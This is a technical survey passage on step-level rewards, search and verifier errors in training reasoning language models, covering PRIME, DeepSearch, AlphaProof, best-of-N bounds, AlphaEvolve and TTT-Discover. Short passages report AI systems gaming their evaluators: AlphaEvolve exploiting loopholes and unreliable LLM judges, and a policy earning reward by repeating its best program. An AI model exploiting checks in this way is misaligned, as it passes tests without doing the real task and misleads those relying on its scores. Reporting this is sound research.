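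In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. The advantages must be accurate across the situations that other policies might reach. They also construct a problem in which using values as step rewards produces a policy whose total reward is at least 1/3 lower than the best policy's, where the maximum is 1.

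### The case for labelling steps

A process reward model can learn from correctness labels without any rollouts. In the usual design, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the model classifies the solution so far at the end of each step, and the training loss excludes all other tokens. The labels are "correct" and "incorrect", sometimes with a "neutral" class between them.

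In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback on math word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of the training solutions, then trained a verifier to predict those judgements. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this approach improved performance by about 8% over a verifier trained only on final answers.

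Step labels can therefore address both the misplaced credit and the faulty reasoning that a 0/1 reward leaves uncorrected. But Lightman and colleagues used their model to choose among candidate solutions, so their gain doesn't show that the same model would be a good reward for training a policy. Human labels are also expensive, especially if developers need new ones each time the policy changes.

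### Are outcome labels statistically worse?

Jia and colleagues argue that outcome labels contain nearly as much usable information as step labels. Their method starts with a fixed set of solutions, each with one total score, and splits it in half. On the first half, it finds the step rewards whose sums best match the totals. It then uses them to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, so that any algorithm designed for step rewards can train on it. For a policy π, the error in the estimated total reward is at most roughly

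$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions considered and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures how well the data covers π. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of a situation and a step, of how often π reaches that combination to how often the policy that produced the data did.

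Suppose π makes a certain choice twice as often as the data policy at each of ten steps, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. Then C is 2, but the corresponding ratio for whole solutions is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Researchers had expected outcome supervision to depend on the larger ratio, because each label applies to a whole solution. Jia and colleagues prove that it can depend on C instead.

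The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. If the method overestimates one step by 0.3 and underestimates the next by 0.3, the total is still right. But if many solutions pass through the same situation, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. Errors that cancel in one combination show up in another, so a method that gets nearly all the totals right can't be far wrong about the parts.

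This argument depends on several assumptions:

- The data covers every policy that training might choose. A more cautious version needs to cover only the best policy.
- The true step rewards are among the functions the method considers.
- The current situation contains everything relevant to the future.
- The data is collected in advance, whereas RLVR keeps generating new solutions.

Language models satisfy the third assumption only if the "situation" includes all the text so far. The final situation then contains nearly the whole solution, so C becomes about as large as the ratio for whole solutions, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Different beginnings also never lead to the same situation, so parts of different solutions in the data can't be recombined. The comparison with step labels still holds formally, because learning from step labels also requires coverage, but both guarantees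 may require an impractical amount of data.

The bound on the number of solutions needed also grows with H³, which is 1,000 for a ten-step solution. The theorem therefore weakens the claim that outcome rewards are fundamentally inadequate, but it doesn't establish which signal will work better with a realistic amount of data.

### DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search early in the model's development but used neither in the final method. Labelling data for process reward models was difficult because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels could be unsatisfactory, and human labelling didn't scale. The reward models were good at ranking finished responses and helping to guide a search, but in large-scale training their benefits didn't justify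 the extra computation, partly because of the overoptimisation described earlier.

For tree search, DeepSeek prompted the policy to mark its reasoning steps with tags. A pretrained value model guided the search for answers, and DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on the results. It planned to repeat this cycle, as AlphaZero does in board games.

There are far more ways to continue a text than moves in a chess position, so DeepSeek limited the number of extensions at each node, which could trap the search in a poor part of the tree. The value model was also hard to train well enough to guide each step, so repeated rounds did not produce the steady improvement seen in games. Search with a pretrained value model could still improve answers at test time. DeepSeek gives no measurements for these attempts and cautions that its failures don't prove the methods can't work.

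More recent results show how much computation searching an unrestricted tree can take. With four continuations per step, a full tree has about a million nodes at depth ten, so a search on a limited budget mostly explores near the root. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of prefixes at each depth. Once a depth reaches its limit, the search can no longer expand shallower prefixes, but it can still backtrack among prefixes at that depth or deeper. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, coding or logic problems, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

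| Search method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54.3% (15,000) | 30.7% (39,000) | 38.8% (36,000) |
| Beam search | 56.9% (10,000) | 34.4% (49,000) | 40.7% (48,000) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% (65,000) | 35.0% (111,000) | 41.2% (115,000) |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4% (21,000) | 38.4% (33,000) | 45.7% (30,000) |

A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the Llama prefixes, while the Qwen models scored their own. Ordinary tree search beat beam search by at most about half a point and used at least twice as many tokens. Limiting the width made backtracking worthwhile, but Xu and colleagues tested this only for finding answers, not for training a policy.

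### DeepSearch: tree search during training

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) scored unfinished solutions using only the verifier's verdicts on finished ones, so they didn't need the kind of value model that had caused DeepSeek trouble. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with 3,000 steps of RLVR, and used search only on problems where it failed all four initial attempts. They saved the correct solutions the search found so that they wouldn't have to search for them again.

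A finished solution scores +1 if correct and −1 otherwise. The search passes this score back to earlier steps, with less weight for steps nearer the beginning. In a correct ten-step solution, the second step receives 0.2 and the ninth receives 0.9. Once a step has appeared in a correct solution, later failures can't lower its score. If a round of search finds only wrong solutions, the method penalises the one with the lowest average entropy, where the policy was most confident.

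These scores aren't estimates of value, since they depend partly on a step's position, and a brilliant opening step gets less credit than a routine final one. Even so, giving each step its own score worked better than giving every step the final score. Wu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Version | Average accuracy |
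|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.70% |
| Basic tree search | 60.27% |
| Revised score updates, same final score for every step | 61.38% |
| Revised score updates, separate score for each step | 61.85% |
| With advantages divided by the standard deviation | 62.27% |
| With only the mean subtracted | 62.32% |
| With candidates compared across the whole tree | 62.95% |

Adding basic tree search made the model worse. The trained model outperformed the starting model only with both the revised updates and separate step scores, and the complete method gained only 1.25 points. Accuracy also depended on which wrong solution the method penalised. The average fell to 62.09% when it penalised a random one and to 61.90% when it penalised the one with the lowest confidence.

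Wu and colleagues emphasise that DeepSearch used 330 GPU hours, compared with 1,883 for a longer run of ordinary training that reached 62.02%. An ordinary run of 326 GPU hours is a closer comparison, and it reached 61.78%, 1.17 points below DeepSearch. The GPU-hour figures all exclude the 24,000 hours used for the starting model.

This is evidence that search can help when ordinary training has nearly stopped improving the model. It comes from one small model and only 50 further training steps, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have kept improving a policy and value model together.

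### PRIME: step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, trains a process reward model alongside the policy without any step labels. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, which starts as a copy of the initial policy. A second copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The reward for each token is

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

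Cui and colleagues set β = 0.05, so a token with probability 0.4 under the reward model and 0.2 under the reference model gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of its token rewards predicts the verifier's verdict on the whole response.

The verdicts constrain only the sums, but the token rewards still have a useful meaning, as *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) explains. If r is the total for a finished response, then $e^{r/\beta}$ equals the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two models. Averaging that ratio over the reference model's continuations of a prefix leaves the ratio for the prefix alone:

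$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}=\sum_{s\le t}r_s$$

The running total of the token rewards is therefore a kind of value for the prefix, an average over its possible continuations that gives extra weight to high-scoring ones. Each token's reward is the change in that value, so it measures progress. In the original experiments, adding step labels that Math-Shepherd estimated from rollouts did not improve results further. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several other ways to do without step labels, such as FreePRM, which derives provisional labels from whether the final answer was correct.

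In each round of PRIME, the policy writes several responses per prompt, and a program checks them. The results update both the reward model and the policy. Cui and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, using rewards of 0 or 1 for mathematics and the share of tests passed for code. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 steps, it averaged 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward as outcome rewards alone. Each step took about 28% longer, so training was roughly twice as fast.

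The reward model had to be updated as the policy changed. A fixed one started out more accurate but got worse, while updated ones improved. Pretraining the reward model on 500,000 extra responses gave worse results than starting from a copy of the policy, perhaps because those responses came from other models.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from assigning credit to individual steps. Cui and colleagues also used the running total only as a baseline, subtracting it from the outcome reward, and this worked much less well than adding up the token rewards. Without discounting, the token rewards from token t to the end sum to

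$$v_{\text{end}}-v_{\text{before }t}$$

where v is the running total. The two versions therefore differ only by $v_{\text{end}}$, the reward model's score for the whole response, which is the same for every token. In this comparison, the advantage came from an additional graded score for the finished response, and finer credit within the response can't explain it.

Summing step rewards also gives the policy many chances to collect rewards that are too high. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an alternative, PURE, which assigns the lowest step reward to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps. If the rewards are 0.3, 0.4, −0.5 and 0.2, the first three steps each receive −0.5. Inflated scores elsewhere therefore can't compensate for one bad step.

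### How small errors compound

Errors in step scores also accumulate during search. If a search without backtracking has a 2% chance at each step of abandoning the last good branch, it will abandon that branch in 18% of ten-step solutions and 64% of fifty-step solutions.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors in value estimates can distort how often each response is sampled, even when every sampled response is correct. In their example, a response is a string of the letters a, b and c, and is correct if it contains no c. The value estimates are exact except for prefixes ending in a, where they are slightly too high. The sampler chooses each letter in proportion to the base model's probability times the estimated value. If the overestimate is 10%, it chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After ten letters, a string of all a's is 1.6 times as likely as it should be. After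 100 letters, it is about 105 times as likely.

In a second example, the estimates are accurate but one step late. They give the same score to every possible next step, so the sampler reproduces the base model's distribution. A late estimate could still help a sampler that was able to go back, by showing that the previous step was a mistake.

Their algorithm, value-guided backtracking (VGB), adds that option. From the current prefix, it gives each possible next step a weight equal to the base model's probability for that step times the estimated value after it. Going back one step gets a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix. Suppose this value is 0.4 and there are two equally likely next steps. If their estimated values are 0.6 and 0.2, the weights for going forward are 0.3 and 0.1, so the algorithm goes back half the time. If both estimates are 0.1, the forward weights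 are 0.05 each, and it goes back 80% of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that backtracking prevents errors from compounding if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the scores for finished responses are exact. The completed responses can then match the intended distribution as closely as required. The number of moves grows roughly with the square of the response's length, as expected for a process that often steps backwards. Many runs also stop on an unfinished response and must be repeated, so the basic algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of the length. A refinement reduces this to the square. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on running time is much higher.

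The experiments were small. In one, a language model completed strings of brackets with a total length of 32. In another, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a simple Python function. VGB produced a more accurate distribution of test-case lengths than the sampler without backtracking, but the variety of types did not clearly differ. VGB usually took more computation. Backtracking also cannot correct a verifier that accepts a wrong final answer, because the main guarantee treats the final score as exact.

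Errors don't compound in the same way if the estimates are consistent with each other, meaning they are the exact values for some set of final scores, even slightly wrong ones. PRIME's running totals have this property by construction, which may help explain why such implicit values have guided token-by-token generation better than separately trained ones.

### AlphaProof: checking steps and estimating the rest

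In formal mathematics, a proof checker can confirm every step, which removes one source of error. In Lean, a proof is built from commands called tactics, which replace the current goal with simpler ones. For example, a proof that n² + n is always even can use a tactic to split the problem into the cases where n is even and where n is odd. Lean checks that the split is legal and lists the two remaining goals. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error and the search can discard that branch. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

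Lean doesn't estimate the value of an unfinished proof, and a legal tactic can leave a goal that is harder than the original or even impossible to prove. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero that combines Lean with a learned network. The network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search uses those estimates to choose where to continue. When a tactic produces several goals, the search has to prove all of them, so a single unprovable goal makes the whole branch fail. The network then trains on what the search finds.

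A bad estimate can waste time or make the search miss a proof, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid one. In DeepSeek's experiments with ordinary text, by contrast, no program could check the individual steps.

To get enough problems, the team used a Gemini-based system to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations will have changed the meaning of the original problem, but an altered statement can still be useful practice.

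At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports that together they reached silver-medal standard. AlphaProof also trained on variations of the competition problems while searching for the answers. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the team still found limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

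Later provers such as BFS-Prover-V2 continue to combine Lean, tree search and repeated training. Models that write proofs in ordinary language have also made progress. At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems this way, without a formal checker for each step, and human graders marked its proofs.

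## What does more search do when the signal is imperfect?

AlphaProof never returns an invalid proof, however long it searches, because Lean rejects all of them. Most other verifiers accept some wrong responses, and a longer search gives them more chances to accept one.

### More samples don't improve precision

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. The probability that an attempt is correct and passes is p·TPR, and the probability that it is wrong and passes is (1 − p)·FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The share of accepted responses that are correct, the precision, is therefore

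$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

If a verifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and a fraction p = 0.10 of candidates are correct, then 0.090/(0.090 + 0.045), or about 67%, of the candidates it accepts are correct. When p = 0.01, that share falls to 0.0090/(0.0090 + 0.0495), or about 15%.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only the chance that something passes. If a search makes N independent attempts and returns a random one of those that pass, it returns a correct response with probability

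$$\text{precision}\times\big[1-(1-s)^N\big]$$

where s is the chance that a single attempt passes, as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves. For the same verifier, the chances of returning a correct or a wrong response are:

| Attempts | Correct, p = 0.10 | Wrong, p = 0.10 | Correct, p = 0.01 | Wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 25.5% | 7.0% | 38.3% |
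| 100 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 84.4% |

In the remaining cases, no response passes. On the harder problem, 100 attempts include at least one correct response 63% of the time, but the search returns a correct one only 15% of the time.

The odds that an accepted response is correct are p/(1 − p) times TPR/FPR. Here TPR/FPR is 18. Eliminating every false negative would raise it only to 20, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 36. False negatives mostly increase the number of attempts needed, so they matter when attempts are scarce. Iyengar analysed patches from a 32-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model as verifier. With a single attempt per bug, filtering out patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second patch to replace a correct one the verifier had rejected. The best policy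 used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

The formula describes one problem at a time, so applying it to an average success rate over many problems can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts on a set of 128 competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

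### Unit tests and weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had earlier measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and judged correctness with much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For most models, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

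Among programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. For some models, this share was so large that even unlimited samples could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. A few problems with poor tests accounted for much of the effect.

A weak model's wrong programs are less likely to pass the tests than a strong model's. Iyengar measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, for 17 models on HumanEval, and it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The weak model's passing programs can still be wrong more often, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests never reject a correct program. With these false positive rates, 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's.

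Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if returning a wrong program does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the harm was large enough, the best limit was zero. For some models, including Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the harm was small.

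A finite limit makes sense even though precision on each problem stays the same, because easy problems drop out of the search first. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with the verifier from the table. After one attempt at each problem, 14% of the accepted responses are wrong. If the search continues until every problem has an accepted response, 45% are wrong. At a penalty of four, returning an answer helps only if precision exceeds 80%, so the later answers do more harm than good.

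### Stricter thresholds and more judges

When a verifier gives scores, its ROC curve shows the true positive rate (TPR) at each false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold varies. If a stricter threshold lowers the TPR from 0.9 to 0.3 and the FPR from 0.05 to 0.005, Youden's index J falls from 0.85 to 0.295. But TPR/FPR rises from 18 to 60, and precision at p = 0.01 rises from 15% to 38%. The search also takes longer, because the expected number of attempts until one passes, 1/s, rises from 17 to 126. So the threshold with the highest J is not necessarily the best for a search with a large budget.

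Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the same trade-off through J and policy coverage. If a search resamples until something passes, its success rate falls short of 100% by

$$(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{p\,J}{s}\Big)$$

This is one minus the precision. A higher J helps if s stays the same, but the strict threshold in the example lowers s more than it lowers J.

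They also consider searches that must stay close to the original policy, with a limit β on the average factor by which the search raises the probability of the responses it returns. If p = 0.1, always returning a correct response requires β = 10, because each correct response becomes ten times as likely. As β rises from a low value, the best permitted policy improves faster than a search with an imperfect verifier, so the gap between them grows. Once the best permitted policy is always correct, raising β further can narrow the gap if the verifier is accurate enough. Beyond some point, raising β makes no difference. Plain resampling does not enforce the limit and violates it whenever β is below 1/s.

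Asking several judges improves the ratio TPR/FPR only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language models judging Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing one judgement with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio fell slightly, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change raised the share solved by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

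### Why best-of-N peaks and declines

With a pass-or-fail verifier, more attempts can only raise the success rate on a problem toward a ceiling. With a graded score, best-of-N performance can decline as N grows, because the search returns higher-scoring responses, whose scores may be less reliable.

For example, suppose that a tenth of a policy's responses are correct and that a reward model scores them above all the wrong ones, except for a worthless response that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts and that gets the highest score of all. This reward model would look almost perfect on a random sample of responses. Best-of-10 returns a correct response 65% of the time, best-of-100 99%, and best-of-1,000 90%. Best-of-10,000 does so only 37% of the time, because the pool usually contains the worthless response.

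Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary responses. The chance that best-of-N returns a given response is at most N times its chance of appearing in one attempt, so the mean squared error on the returned response is at most Nε², and its average error is at most √N·ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall from a comparison policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

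$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

C measures how far the comparison policy is from the original one, in the same way as β above. The first term falls as the search finds better responses, and the second grows as it finds more of the reward model's mistakes. Ignoring the logarithm, the sum is smallest when N is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the error would raise the best N by about 59%.

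Huang and colleagues prove that this worst case can occur, but the declines Gao and colleagues measured were much gentler. Whether a given search declines depends on its highest-scoring responses. Iyengar shows that, as N grows, the success rate on a problem approaches the share of top-scoring responses that are correct. The same scoring method can do well by this standard on one benchmark and badly on another. Choosing by a score that combined many judges and reward models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by judges' verdicts. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judgement.

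A reward model can also be wrong throughout the range. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive an approximate gain for best-of-N of

$$\rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true rewards, σ is the spread of the true rewards and c is a constant. With a negative ρ, every extra sample makes the result worse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to pick titles for scholarly papers in the style of particular authors, and found a negative correlation on 46% of the requests. Overall, its choices were no better than random. The true reward here was only word overlap with the author's own title. The formula assumes a linear relationship between the two scores, so it can't describe a gain on one prompt that rises and then falls.

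### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-N uses one number to control both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues separate them in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It sets a cutoff λ and gives each response a weight of

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\hat r-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\Big\}$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score and β is now a setting for caution. The algorithm chooses λ so that the average weight is 1, then samples a response with probability proportional to its weight.

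If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, then with β = 0.2 the cutoff is 0.33, and the algorithm chooses the first three with probabilities of 71%, 21% and 8%. With β = 0.1, it always chooses the top one. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a weight can't exceed about 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, a misleading response that appears once in 10,000 attempts would therefore be returned in at most about one in 900 searches, however large N is.

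Because the algorithm is cautious, it sometimes passes over the best response. Its worst-case shortfall, however, is proportional to √C·ε, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N's shortfall may be no smaller than ε^(2/3), even with the ideal N. If ε is 0.01, these rates are 0.01 and 0.046, leaving out C, constants and logarithms.

The measured benefit is less clear. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. These are changes in accuracy relative to a single attempt, in per cent:

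| Test and reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, weakest reward model | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K, largest reward model | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MATH, weakest reward model | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| MATH, largest reward model | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, since it used the best β for each test but a fixed N for best-of-N. The small gains fit the theory, because best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when every response is either right or wrong.

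### When accepted responses become training data

In expert iteration, a wrong response that passes becomes an example for the policy to imitate. How many examples are wrong depends on how developers collect them. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard problems, making the same number of attempts at each problem and keeping every response that passes gives a dataset in which 14% of responses are wrong. Searching until every problem has one accepted solution, and keeping only that solution, raises the figure to 45%. More search covers hard problems better, but the labels for those problems are worse.

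The effect on later rounds depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or systematic. Suppose the policy learns to reproduce its accepted responses exactly. If the errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a correct response by 18, so a success rate of 1% becomes 15%, then 77%, then 98%. Repeated training can therefore pass the ceiling that applies to a single search. If instead the 5% false positive rate comes from one kind of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, the first round again gives 15%, but the other 85% of responses are now wrong answers of that kind. They all pass in the next round, and the success rate falls to 14%.

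These are calculations about an idealised learner. Stroebl and colleagues hypothesise that weak models with imperfect verifiers can't produce good enough data to train competitive reasoning models, but they trained no models to test this. Rajan's audit shows that wrong patches reach training data, but it didn't measure how much harm they do.

### When the score is the objective

Some searches have an objective that a program can calculate, such as the running time of a piece of code or the size of a geometric arrangement. The program doesn't have to predict anyone's judgement, and a higher score means a better result as long as the solution is valid.

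AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches in this way. It keeps a population of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes modified versions. An evaluator runs and scores these, and the high-scoring programs become the basis for the next generation. The language model's parameters never change. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. Each program was usually a search method with a fixed time limit, scored by the best mathematical object it found. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several.

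AlphaEvolve's success depended partly on the form of the score. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A continuous score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful. The obvious alternative, counting the touching pairs, would score a near miss no higher than a wide gap. AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly on problems that lacked a smooth score.

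The system also found loopholes in the evaluators. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, and an evaluator that checks only a finite set of points will miss a dip below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues also saw the system exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models used in evaluation. This kind of search needs only one final object, so researchers can check that object much more carefully than they could check every candidate. In one case, other AI systems proved that a construction worked and then formalised the proof in Lean.

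### Training on a single problem

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds reinforcement learning to this kind of search. It uses GRPO to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on its own attempts at the problem it is trying to solve. One task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ThetaEvolve reached 2.63598308, compared with 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve, which uses larger models. It also lowered a bound from 1.503164 to 1.503133 in a problem about autocorrelation, which measures how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself.

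Even without training, search beat AlphaEvolve at circle packing. But training consistently improved the results across two models and four problems, and the trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on.

Training required changes to the reward. When a program is close to the record, most modifications make it worse, so the policy could earn high rewards by repeating the best program it had seen. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a negative reward to any program already in the database. On some problems, all the useful scores lay in a narrow range, such as 0.90 to 0.96, so they rescaled such ranges to 0 to 3. Without rescaling, the gap between valid and invalid programs would be much larger than the differences among valid ones.

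They also found that small details of an evaluator can change the problem. Their circle-packing evaluator allowed overlaps of up to one part in a million, so they shrank the circles slightly to meet the strict rules. AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for another autocorrelation problem contained errors, and once they fixed these, their result was no longer comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

### One best solution or a high average?

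GRPO trains a policy to raise its average reward, but a search for a record needs only one success. Suppose one policy always scores 0.9, while another scores 0.5 on 99% of attempts and 1.0 on the rest. The first has a much higher average, but the second will almost certainly score 1.0 at least once in 500 attempts.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed TTT-Discover around this difference. For each starting solution, it maximises

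$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where R is the reward and β determines how strongly the highest rewards dominate. Each attempt's advantage is its value of $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average value, minus 1, before a KL penalty. With β = 20, four attempts would compare as follows:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | TTT-Discover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.72 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.47 | −0.57 |
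| 0.9 | +0.47 | −0.57 |
| 1.0 | +0.78 | +2.15 |

GRPO reinforces all three good attempts, while TTT-Discover reinforces only the best one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during training because a large value makes the early stages unstable and a small one gives too little signal later.

The search uses a rule like the one in tree search to choose which earlier solution to improve, but it ranks each solution by the best result that came from it instead of the average. This makes sense when the evaluator is exact, but with a noisy one, a single mistakenly high score could keep a bad branch at the top indefinitely.

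TTT-Discover trained the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps of 512 attempts, at about $500 per problem. The comparison with best-of-N used the same model and the same 25,600 attempts:

| Problem | Previous best | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
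| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

TriMul is an operation used in protein-structure prediction, and the best previous programs for it were human entries in a programming competition. Training produced programs that beat those entries, but sampling alone fell far short of them, although it was enough to set a record on the Erdős problem. TTT-Discover set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality, only matched the best known circle packings, and did not significantly beat the top human entry in a second chip-programming competition.

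Even an exact score may leave something out. The competition's organisers noted that the TriMul program stored intermediate results at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

Training a large model for each problem is expensive. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by training only a small model that proposes changes, which a larger model with fixed parameters turns into code. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, an 8-billion-parameter model paired with the much stronger GLM-5.2 scored 91.89, compared with 83.72 for TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b. Most of that lead seems to come from GLM-5.2. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the code for both methods, the method with the small model scored 83.19, slightly below TTT-Discover, but its training cost about 58% less.

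## Do random verifier errors only slow training?

Random errors make correct and incorrect responses harder to tell apart, but they don't favour any particular wrong answer. Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO predicts that, as long as Youden's index J is positive, such errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Experiments support this prediction for some kinds of noise, but it fails for others, most clearly when the answer key contains the policy's own mistakes.

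### How the share of wrong responses changes

Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the policy's response is wrong. Suppose one parameter z sets this probability through the logistic function, so $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is then 1 − p for a wrong response and −p for a correct one. Averaging advantage times gradient over both kinds of response gives the expected change in z:

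$$p(1-p)\,A_{\text{wrong}}-(1-p)\,p\,A_{\text{correct}}=-p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{wrong}})$$

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which adds a second factor of p(1 − p). Correct responses earn J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), which gives the gap between the advantages. With learning rate η, the result is

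$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad \sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\quad q=\text{TPR}-Jp$$

where q is the share of responses that the verifier accepts.

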